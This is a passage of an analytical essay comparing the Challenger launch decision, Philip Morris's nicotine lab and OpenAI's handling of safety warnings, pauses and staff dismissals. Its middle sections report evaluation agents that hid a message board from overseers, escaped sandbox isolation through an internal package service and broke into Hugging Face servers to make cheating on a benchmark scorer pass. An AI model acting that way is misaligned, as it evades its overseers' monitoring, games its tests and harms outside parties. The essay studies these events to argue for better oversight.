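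People also find ways around an alarm that goes off too often. In July 1985, after finding erosion on a secondary O-ring, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches, which rightly put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and the officials above him knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Staff at AI developers could likewise come to treat "cannot rule out" as a formality if every new model lands in the top category and ships anyway.

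The arithmetic is also harder for AI. If a three-month delay would cut the risk of a catastrophe by one in a thousand, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would cost more than a thousand times as much as the delay. That might well be true of the worst outcomes researchers discuss. But nobody has 23 earlier launches from which to estimate the reduction in risk, and two people who accept the same rule can easily disagree about that reduction by a factor of 100. NASA could have waited until Thursday for warmer weather in Florida, but a three-month delay makes a model safer only if somebody uses the time to test it or improve its safeguards.

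The best available answer is a set of graded limits that the developer fixes before it has any results. McDonald came close to describing such limits for the boosters when he testified that he could see why NASA disputed the 53-degree limit, but could never see why it would accept a recommendation to launch below 40. A rule like that might have allowed normal launches above 53 degrees, required new test data and the engineers' agreement between 40 and 53, and forbidden launches below 40. Mulloy could then have had most of his winter launches, and nobody would have needed to argue late at night about launching at 29 degrees.

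Thiokol's managers did the reverse. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the commission, asked Mason whether there was any temperature at which they would have said no, and whether 28 degrees would have made a difference. Mason said that they had been addressing the specific condition, "not looking for a threshold". McDonald had asked for the lowest safe launch temperature the afternoon before the launch, but Thiokol gave him a recommendation to launch instead.

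For a model, the lowest band might cover cases where tests show it can't do the dangerous thing, and the developer could release it normally. In a middle band, where tests can't rule the ability out, release would depend on evidence that the safeguards hold against people trying hard to defeat them. In the top band, where the ability is clear or the possible harm is extreme, training itself would stop until someone had made a safety case and someone else had accepted it. Whoever wants to proceed would have to prove more in each higher band. A false alarm in the middle band would then lead to some weeks of testing rather than a cancelled product, so it would be easier to tolerate many false alarms.

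Such limits have to specify exactly what they measure. The boosters already had a limit of 40 degrees, but it didn't help. McDonald thought it applied to the whole motor, while Mulloy said it referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55 that night. McDonald called this ridiculous, since such a mass of fuel would barely cool even after hours in subzero air, but Mulloy had the stronger case on the wording. A limit on a model's "cyber capability" could lead to the same dispute unless it specifies the tests, the tools the model may use and whether its safeguards are on.

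Graded limits leave several problems unsolved. For now, the company that wants to launch usually chooses the numbers, and it can change them between one model and the next, as Anthropic did. There is no published method for deciding how much evidence is enough to "rule out" an ability in a system with so many possible uses. A developer that keeps strict limits alone still faces the problem Anthropic raised, because its limits don't bind anyone else.

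## Schedule pressure and short development cycles

A developer that has fixed its limits in advance still has to decide how long to spend checking a model against them, and it often does this by counting back from the launch date. Schedule pressure means using a date, a launch rate or a rival's progress as a reason to shorten or skip a safety step. Managers can use it to overrule an objection that nobody disputes, because they can agree that a test would be useful and still say there is no time for it.

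### The shuttle's flight rate

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make spaceflight routine and economical, which required frequent flights. The agency originally planned up to 60 launches a year, according to the congressional audit office GAO, and had cut its maximum to 24 before the Challenger accident. It flew nine missions in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident doubted that it could have flown all 15. After the accident, a National Academies assessment estimated that the three remaining orbiters could sustain eight to ten flights a year.

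The target took time, parts and people that safety work also needed. NASA's two crew simulators could train astronauts for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. The agency had put off buying spare parts, so technicians took them from one orbiter to fly another. Of the roughly 300 parts that Challenger needed for its last flight, 45 came from elsewhere in the fleet. Some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield told the commission that somebody would have had to "stand up and say we have got to slip the launch" for the first time later in 1986.

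Flights also came too fast for NASA to learn from them. It held the top-level readiness review for Challenger's last flight while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days after the review, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found O-ring erosion in a field joint, the type of joint that would fail on Challenger. Marshall had the result by the day before the launch, too late for the formal review. In the cycle that Vaughan described, NASA at least inspected the boosters before deciding to fly again, but by January 1986 it was approving the next flight before the inspection was done.

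Everyone who played a key part in the decision to launch swore to the commission that nobody outside had pressured them. The commission also found no support for a rumour that NASA wanted the crew in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address. But it concluded, in a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*, that the country's reliance on the shuttle had put "a relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. Both findings can be true. Managers who have already committed to a flight rate don't need an order to hurry, so an investigator who looks only for such an order will miss most schedule pressure.

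Some dates really are fixed. NASA planned to launch two probes towards Jupiter in May 1986 on a new and hazardous booster called Centaur. If it missed the launch period, it would have to wait a year for the planets to line up again. In the rush, it left off safety improvements that it had approved for a later military version. After the Challenger accident, it set aside more than $75 million to add them. Challenger's own launch could have waited two days for warmer weather.

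A deadline can also be a fair reason to prefer one safety measure to another. The heat shield of NASA's Orion capsule lost large chunks on a test flight in 2022. NASA said that redesigning it before sending astronauts around the Moon would take too long, and changed the capsule's path back to Earth instead. Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026) acknowledges that an observer would struggle to tell whether this was "launch fever". It would help to know whether NASA's engineers would have considered the new path safe enough if they had no launch date to meet.

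### Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985

Thiokol had evidence about cold O-rings ten months before the accident. In March 1985, at Arnie Thompson's request, the company squeezed a ring between two plates, then pulled the plates apart at roughly the speed a booster joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. In a real joint, the damage happened within 0.6 seconds of ignition. Boisjoly recalls in *Pre-Disaster Background* that Thiokol's engineering managers considered these preliminary results too sensitive to release, and that NASA first saw them in July.

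In June, engineers inspected a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed, and hot gas had eroded the backup ring. Boisjoly feared the same failure in a field joint, where the backup was less reliable. On 31 July, Boisjoly (1985) sent a memo to Lund, the vice president who would be told six months later to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The memo argued that the accepted position, to keep flying without fear of failure while the company studied better designs, was mistaken. Boisjoly asked for an official team to work on the joints full time, with the authority to act.

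The memo led Thiokol to make the team official, and it first met on 15 August. But NASA kept flying while the team worked, and five more shuttle flights returned safely before the Challenger accident. Thiokol also didn't give the team the people it needed. The team asked for three specialists and four to six technicians, but Kilminster, the vice president who later signed the launch recommendation, thought this unnecessary and told the members to see each task through the company themselves. Boisjoly complained in a report of 4 October that a purchase order passed through six to eight people before anyone placed it, and that the laboratory had been waiting since mid-September for a piece of test equipment. He resented spending weekends on work he thought he could have done during the week.

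Schedule pressure could therefore delay a fix even though managers at Thiokol accepted the warning and formed a team. Other work had equal priority, and the flights went on. If Boisjoly had won a halt to flights instead of a team, Thiokol would have had a strong reason to find him a few technicians.

Boisjoly's October report ended with the complaint that upper management seemed to feel the booster programme was "ours for sure". He was angry and guessing at what his superiors thought, but he could be right even though the commission found that Thiokol reversed its recommendation in January to accommodate a major customer. A supplier that feels sure of its contract has little reason to hurry an expensive repair, but it may be very reluctant to stop the customer's launch, since that is the quickest way to put the contract at risk. In both cases the company's interest in keeping NASA happy favoured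 flying on time, although NASA thought the repair was going too slowly and sent an engineer to Utah that October.

But Marshall didn't want outsiders to know how urgent the problem was. Boisjoly says Marshall told him to talk only about improving the joints when he addressed about 130 seal experts at a conference that month. He asked them for suggestions but got none.

### The warning emails at OpenAI

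Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The *New York Times* reported the exchange on 29 September 2026, in an article Business Standard also published as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

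Reporters viewed messages in which the employees set out their worries, so the warnings are well supported. It's unclear from the article whether the reporters also read the executives' answer or only heard about it. The workers, unnamed because they had no permission to speak, claim that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards. Nobody has published the emails or their exact dates, so outsiders can't tell whether the two employees foresaw an escape or had a narrower complaint. According to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times (2026) ran with the same article, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

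OpenAI's own account supports the two employees on the main point. The company had tools that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of trouble, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

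When safety staff ask for monitoring, they are also asking for time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If a developer has no computing power to spare, tests that used to take five weeks would take six. An executive who believes the monitoring is useful may still refuse it to avoid the extra week.

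This is the closest AI parallel to Boisjoly's memo because it involves a specific warning, recipients with authority to act on it, and a release date as the reason for going ahead. The case would be stronger if the emails were public, as the July memo has been since Boisjoly read it to the commission.

### From the first signs to the breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove it succeeded. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution. The agents were meant to work separately, without internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service called Artifactory. They found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet through this service.

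The first message on the agents' message board dates from 12 May 2026, during the training of an internal research model. Later that month an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents on the internet, which they should not have been able to access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June that responders traced to the board, and the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents generated so much traffic that Artifactory broke down. Security staff blocked one route that the agents had used to gain privileges. They also rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the board, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered.

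By 8 July the agents had set up a new board. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had left exposed, and the next day agents ran their own commands on the company's servers. They eventually reached 41 of them and downloaded four private code repositories. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that used the board and 700 that joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already knew how to produce the hidden strings by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that the cheating would pass.

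Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the day after.

The break-in came about six and a half weeks after the first sighting in late May. Boisjoly's team, which had six months, was still waiting for equipment after nine weeks. An AI developer's safety team working at that speed could not have prevented the break-in.

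OpenAI restarted its evaluations before anyone had pieced together what the earlier ones had shown, much as NASA approved Challenger's launch before inspectors had seen the boosters from the previous flight. It is harder to tell whether haste was the cause. OpenAI blames gaps in monitoring and weak procedures for passing on warnings. It doesn't mention release dates, so the evidence for schedule pressure comes from the emails. The staff on call in June may simply have misjudged a strange alert that looks clearer to us than it did to them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

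### The pauses

OpenAI first paused research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It then stopped reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Separately, on 7 August the company said it would slow the development of Astra because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason.

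OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", although it gave no figures. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under a rule like that, the people on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to pause.

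The pauses were also short. NASA grounded the shuttle for nearly three years after Challenger. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after saying that the model might be at the Critical level. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company was unwilling to wait longer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that developers should aim to give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, however long that takes.

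Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that a few days before OpenAI announced its pause, its main rival, Anthropic, had declared that a pause on its own most capable models wasn't required if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were expected to go public, and Axios noted that they might release models on different timetables. By 2 September, Anthropic had also paused some of its work, and Fortune (2026) wrote that the two companies seemed to be competing over which took safety more seriously.

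### Older security warnings and Robinson's resignation

A November 2026 Reuters article, carried by NDTV, reported that OpenAI staff had been warning about security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five unnamed sources said employees took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some employees came to think management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Three of the sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sealed environments in which researchers test new models.

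Named people and written records support parts of the story. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Three unnamed people told Reuters that in 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. OpenAI also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source told Reuters that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work.

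Most of these older warnings were about spies and thieves breaking in, whereas the Hugging Face breach involved agents getting out. The warnings support the claim that OpenAI generally put speed ahead of security, but they don't show that anyone predicted the events of July. The complaint about unreviewed test environments is the closest to a prediction.

In 2024, The Decoder reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a single week. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) records that in May of that year, after two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research had resigned, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman said it was fine if safety work delayed releases. Testing has changed a great deal since, so the one-week figure is weak evidence of how OpenAI works now. The promise is still relevant because,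 if the *Times* is right, executives later gave two employees the opposite answer.

Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports, explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this no longer works for systems as capable as the current ones. He respected his former colleagues but thought a company rushing from launch to launch couldn't take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where slow planning and layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, also reports the company's reply. OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, and that it would not let its models become more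 capable than it could safely manage.

OpenAI calls the approach Robinson criticised iterative deployment, in which it releases systems step by step and learns from how people use them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes the company's argument that, if AI improves gradually, the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that OpenAI's post making this argument nudged the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). That would be the same demand for proof that Thiokol's engineers faced.

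Iterative deployment is a reasonable policy if mistakes are small enough to survive and the company learns from each release before making the next. Robinson's objection is mainly about the first condition. The shuttle program did not meet the second, because flights came faster than NASA could learn from them. The Hugging Face breach raises another problem, because the agents did their damage before release, when there was no earlier deployment of that model to learn from.

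### What a short cycle does to an objector

Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches in at most three and a half years, or about one every three and a half months. In 1985, NASA launched a shuttle about every six weeks. AI launches are not obviously more frequent than shuttle flights were, though OpenAI also released models that he didn't work on. The bigger difference is that every shuttle flight used the same booster joint, so Boisjoly could add evidence of new damage to his case after each flight, whereas a new AI model may behave quite differently from the last one. A tester who showed that a model concealed its actions may have to show it again for its successor a few months later, and she may have only a few weeks to do it.

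Frequent launches also mean frequent arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an objection has a 10 per cent chance of changing a launch, and that after each defeat the objector has a 10 per cent chance of giving up. Her chance of ever winning is then about 53 per cent, and on average she will lose nearly five times before she either wins or gives up. Those figures are the same for monthly and yearly launches, but with monthly launches she wins or gives up much sooner. If people mostly leave for other reasons, such as a better job offer, frequent launches improve her chance of winning because she gets more attempts before she goes.

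Short development cycles can also vindicate an objector while she still works at the company. In the chemical industry, objectors have sometimes waited decades. The two OpenAI employees waited months. Like Boisjoly, they were vindicated only after an accident, but this one killed nobody, and the company then made monitoring compulsory for the kind of test they seem to have been worried about. Such quick vindication depends on a visible event. If the agents had done their damage less noticeably, the same emails would now look like needless worry.

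Short development cycles also mean that another decision comes soon. While an engineer overruled on a bridge design may never see the company build another like it, a tester overruled on one model can ask for the missing safeguard to be a condition of the next, and can cite anything that went wrong in the meantime.

Delaying one model matters less when others are available. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026, its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. Centaur's probes had no substitute, and a missed launch would have delayed their scientists by a year. Having other models available should make a single objection easier to accept, but it often doesn't because the developer also considers what it would lose to a rival.

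### A four-week review and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the median time that a model stays in the lead at about seven weeks. Suppose a developer has just finished a model that would lead for seven weeks if released now, and the developer can't affect when a rival's next model will overtake it. Holding the model back for a one-week safety review would use up 14 per cent of that lead, a four-week review would use up 57 per cent, and a seven-week review would use up all of it.

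Suppose each week in the lead brings the developer $100 million in sales. Rivals would otherwise have made $80 million of those sales, and the other $20 million is new spending by customers who value a better model.

| Length of review | Weeks left in the lead | Cost to the developer | Cost to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 6 | $100 million | $20 million |
| 2 weeks | 5 | $200 million | $40 million |
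| 4 weeks | 3 | $400 million | $80 million |
| 7 weeks | 0 | $700 million | $140 million |

The industry loses only a fifth as much because most of the developer's lost sales go to its rivals. Suppose a four-week review would reduce the model's expected harm by $200 million. By the rule for deciding whether to delay, the review is worthwhile for everyone together, since it costs them $80 million. But it costs the developer $400 million, so the developer would skip it even if it had to pay for all the harm itself. In this example, any four-week review that reduces expected harm by between $80 million and $400 million is worth doing but won't happen if the developer considers only its own costs.

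If every developer had to carry out the same four-week review, every release would move back four weeks, each model would still lead for seven weeks, and no developer would lose sales to a rival. This is why OpenAI's pause was riskier for the company in mid-August, when Anthropic was saying it didn't need to pause, than it was by September, when Anthropic had paused some work too. An executive who tells safety staff "we can't afford four weeks" may therefore be right about a review that only their company carries out, but wrong about one required of every developer.

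The example probably exaggerates the developer's loss. Few customers change supplier every seven weeks, and many choose a model for its price or because their software already works with it. But seven weeks is a median, so half of all leads are shorter, and a developer can't know in advance how long its lead will last. A delay could also hurt the industry more than the table suggests. OpenAI expects openly available models to match its own at cyberattacks soon. If so, a delay also gives defenders less time to use the better model to find and fix security flaws.

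A review shortens a developer's lead only by the time it runs after the model is otherwise ready. If a ten-week review starts eight weeks before training ends, it delays the release by two weeks. Safety staff who want a long review therefore have good reason to ask for it early, before anyone has announced a release date. Starting early works less well for a model than for a booster joint, because a model keeps changing until its training stops, and staff will have to repeat some tests on the final version.

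## Reassignment, dismissal and the closing of research teams

A tester who loses an argument over one launch can raise it again at the next, as long as she still has the job. The company can end the argument without answering it by moving her to other work, dismissing her, or cutting her team's resources until nobody is left to do the research. Each of these is retaliation if the company does it because she raised a concern. But companies also take these steps for ordinary reasons, and outsiders seldom see enough to know the real reason.

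Reassigning an employee who objects does the company the least harm. The company keeps her knowledge and can call the change a reorganisation, and her colleagues may disagree about what it meant. If the company dismisses her, it loses her skills, perhaps to a rival, and gives her a reason to talk to lawyers and reporters. Dismissal also frightens her colleagues, especially if they don't know what she did wrong. If the company closes her team, it loses the research, but it also prevents future objections, because nobody will run the experiments that would have led to them. Colleagues conclude that the subject is unwelcome, whoever raises it.

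### McDonald and Boisjoly after the accident

Thirteen days after Challenger broke apart, the presidential commission questioned NASA managers in a closed session in Washington. Allan McDonald, who was sitting at the back, thought their answers left out the main point. He stood up and told the commissioners that Thiokol had recommended not launching below 53 degrees. About two weeks later he and Roger Boisjoly described the teleconference in public testimony.

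Thiokol then took McDonald off the booster motor project he had directed and gave him a vaguer job with hardly any staff. Boisjoly kept the title of seal coordinator, but the company cut him off from NASA and from the redesign of the joint, which he knew better than almost anyone. The two men told the commission about this in May 1986. Its chairman, William Rogers, rebuked Thiokol's executives, who denied that they were punishing anybody.

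Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, then proposed a resolution to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The company restored McDonald's standing and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. The shuttle flew 110 more times after Challenger, and no other crew died because of a booster joint failure. McDonald stayed at the company until he retired in 2001.

Boisjoly fared much worse. Some colleagues blamed him for endangering their jobs, in a part of Utah that depended heavily on Thiokol. Congress could threaten the company because the government was the main customer for its boosters, but it could not make Boisjoly's colleagues forgive him. He went on leave that summer, doctors diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder, and he never returned. A federal court dismissed his lawsuits against Thiokol, and he later lectured on engineering ethics.

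### The nicotine laboratory at Philip Morris

Philip Morris hired Victor DeNoble in 1980 to help find a substitute for nicotine that would act on the brain without straining the heart. To test a substitute, he first had to measure the effects of nicotine itself. He and Paul Mele gave rats a lever that delivered a dose through a thin tube in a vein. The rats pressed more for nicotine than for salt water, which made nicotine a "reinforcer", a standard sign that people may come to abuse a drug. Acetaldehyde, another substance in cigarette smoke, was also a reinforcer, and the two together had a stronger effect than either alone.

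DeNoble and Mele also reported that the rats showed no physical dependence when the nicotine stopped, and Philip Morris later cited this in its defence. But the company made them withdraw a paper on the lever experiments that they had submitted to the journal *Psychopharmacology* in 1983. That summer a smoker named Rose Cipollone had sued several tobacco companies, and DeNoble later testified that managers worried about how the data would affect court cases. He also recalled an executive asking why he should risk a billion-dollar business on rats pressing a lever.

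In April 1984 managers told the two men to stop work and kill the animals. Both soon left the company. They could not tell Congress about the experiments until 1994, when Philip Morris released them from their confidentiality agreements. The judge who ruled against the industry in 2006 treated the lab's closure as part of a deliberate suppression of nicotine research.

Closing the laboratory ended its search for a safer substitute, so Philip Morris gave up a possible product as well as two scientists. The public also had to wait for the finding that rats readily dose themselves with nicotine. William Corrigall and Kathleen Coen, who worked in Toronto, published it in 1989, about six years after DeNoble and Mele withdrew their paper. Other scientists could repeat the work because they could buy nicotine and rats, but nobody outside an AI developer can repeat an experiment on a model the developer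 hasn't released.

### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

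Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for quite some time and had reached a breaking point. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed insiders, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Sutskever left too, and OpenAI closed the team, saying it would integrate the group more deeply into its other research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that, excluding administrative and communications staff, only three of the ten contributors to a December 2023 post about the team's grants still worked at OpenAI.

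OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to the alignment problem. News reports usually describe a stronger promise, of 20 per cent of all its computing power for the Superalignment team. OpenAI called the team its main bet on the problem, but it could also count other teams' work towards the 20 per cent. The amount promised also didn't grow with the company. If OpenAI set aside a fifth of its computing power and its total then doubled every year, the share would fall to 10 per cent after one year, 5 per cent after two and 1.25 per cent after four. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the researchers a shrinking share of its computing power. It published no figures on what they received.

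Unlike DeNoble and Mele, the Superalignment researchers had not produced a result that their company wanted to hide, and OpenAI published their first paper in December 2023. Computing power is scarce for everyone at an AI developer, and OpenAI closed the team only after both leaders had resigned. So this looks more like a series of ordinary budget decisions that left a team short of resources than an order to close a laboratory. The effect on dissent may be similar, though. A team with its own head can demand resources and complain publicly when it doesn't get them, as Leike did, but researchers spread across other groups have to ask managers who have other goals.

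OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team that October and broke up its Preparedness team in August 2026. It had moved Preparedness's first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry was the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power. But Mądry is not publicly known to have raised any objection that the move might have been meant to silence. The move may have been effectively a promotion, or a punishment, and outsiders can't tell whether there was a dispute.

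### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that he had shared his security memo with board members and had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Sam Altman. He said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

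Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, stressed that Aschenbrenner's account was only one side of the story, but noted that OpenAI had not responded to it after more than a week. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that July that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his departure. His case is easier to assess than most because he says the company told him exactly what he had done wrong. Sending an internal document to outsiders can be a real breach of the rules, but a company that wanted to get rid of a critic might also welcome such a breach as grounds for dismissal.

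Ryan Beiermeister faced a different kind of accusation, that she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She was the OpenAI vice president in charge of product policy, the rules on what people may do with the company's products. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She worried about its effects on users and doubted that the company could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her over the discrimination allegation in early January, after a leave of absence. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

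Outsiders have even less to go on here than in Aschenbrenner's case. Somebody could eventually publish the document sent to three researchers, but a complaint about how a manager treated a colleague may depend on conversations that only a few people heard. Those people also have a fair claim to privacy. She was dismissed before a launch she opposed, which is a reason to ask questions, but the timing can't show whether the complaint was true or whether OpenAI would have acted on it anyway.

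### The dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak were known for arguing that AI companies should keep their models' reasoning readable. In the summer of 2026 they made this case inside OpenAI, opposing new designs that might hide more of the reasoning. Balesni discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the version he sent. Korbak had another reason to be in touch with Greenblatt, because METR had hired him to help read the logs of the Hugging Face breach. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had signed a public letter calling for slower AI development.

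On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, security staff called in the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had chatted with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, using a setting that deletes messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 pm, and dismissed them.

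Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that a security guard then walked him out. Balesni gave a similar account in a post that KJZZ quoted, saying he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took to mean that he had leaked company secrets. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Wang said the company had given her this access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked it to. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and reported it at once.

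In their four-page letter of 8 October, the three wrote that they had worked "within the working norms of the time" and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They denied giving The Information its story. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to preserve monitorability, let its researchers go on talking openly with outside experts, and keep its promise to bring in outside assessors. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with safety groups.

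OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that they agreed about outside assessors and monitorability. They stood by the dismissals, citing "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the text in Financial Express. They said the company is very forgiving of honest mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said Wang's access to the email account was not in itself a problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

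Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November. The letter had no legal force, so OpenAI could decide how much to answer.

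On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the Hugging Face breach on a company culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. The state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so a court could decide the case without asking why three employees lost their jobs. The suit could still bring out internal messages about how managers treated warnings, as lawsuits did in the tobacco industry, but that may take a long time. The attorney general complains that OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

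### Why the motive is so hard to prove

A company that dismissed safety researchers would say they had mishandled sensitive information whether the real reason was leaking or being troublesome, so the statement is almost no help in telling the two apart. Even a confirmed breach would help less than it seems to, because safety work creates so many chances for one. Korbak couldn't have done his job without discussing OpenAI's private logs with outsiders. Balesni had permission to discuss a proposal about model designs with a man who was not allowed to know about OpenAI's own designs, so one careless sentence could have broken the rules. Investigators who searched the phone of anyone in such a job would probably find a breach.

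The accused employee is also in a poor position to reply. To show that a piece of information was harmless, Balesni might have to say what it was, which would be a further breach. The messages that could clear him may have been deleted automatically. Korbak calls automatic deletion a basic security precaution, and in Silicon Valley it is, but an investigator looking for a leak will find it suspicious. It also weakens OpenAI's case, because the company can't produce deleted messages as proof of a leak.

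OpenAI has some good reasons to say little publicly. The details may be secret, and an employer that publishes accusations against former staff risks a defamation suit. Those reasons don't explain why it would not tell the three in writing what they had done. But lawyers often advise employers to write down as little as possible, and Californian employers usually don't need to give a reason. The missing explanation is therefore weak evidence of a bad motive, though it makes OpenAI's account impossible to check.

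Thiokol's treatment of McDonald and Boisjoly was much easier to judge. They had testified in public, on a known date. Nobody accused them of breaking a rule, and the company had moved them away from the work it most needed them for. The commission could also question Thiokol's executives in person. The table lists the kinds of evidence that would help most in an AI case, and what the public knows about October 2026.

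| Evidence | Points to discipline | Points to retaliation | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given at the time | Names an act and a rule | Mentions only lost trust | The three say they got nothing in writing |
| The rule itself | Staff knew it and managers enforced it | Managers had let others ignore it | OpenAI says it had not approved Signal; the letter says the three followed normal practice |
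| Colleagues who did the same | Also dismissed | Kept their jobs if they were not critics | OpenAI questioned others; what happened to them is unknown |
| Start of the investigation | Followed a leak | Followed an objection | Followed the article of 1 September |
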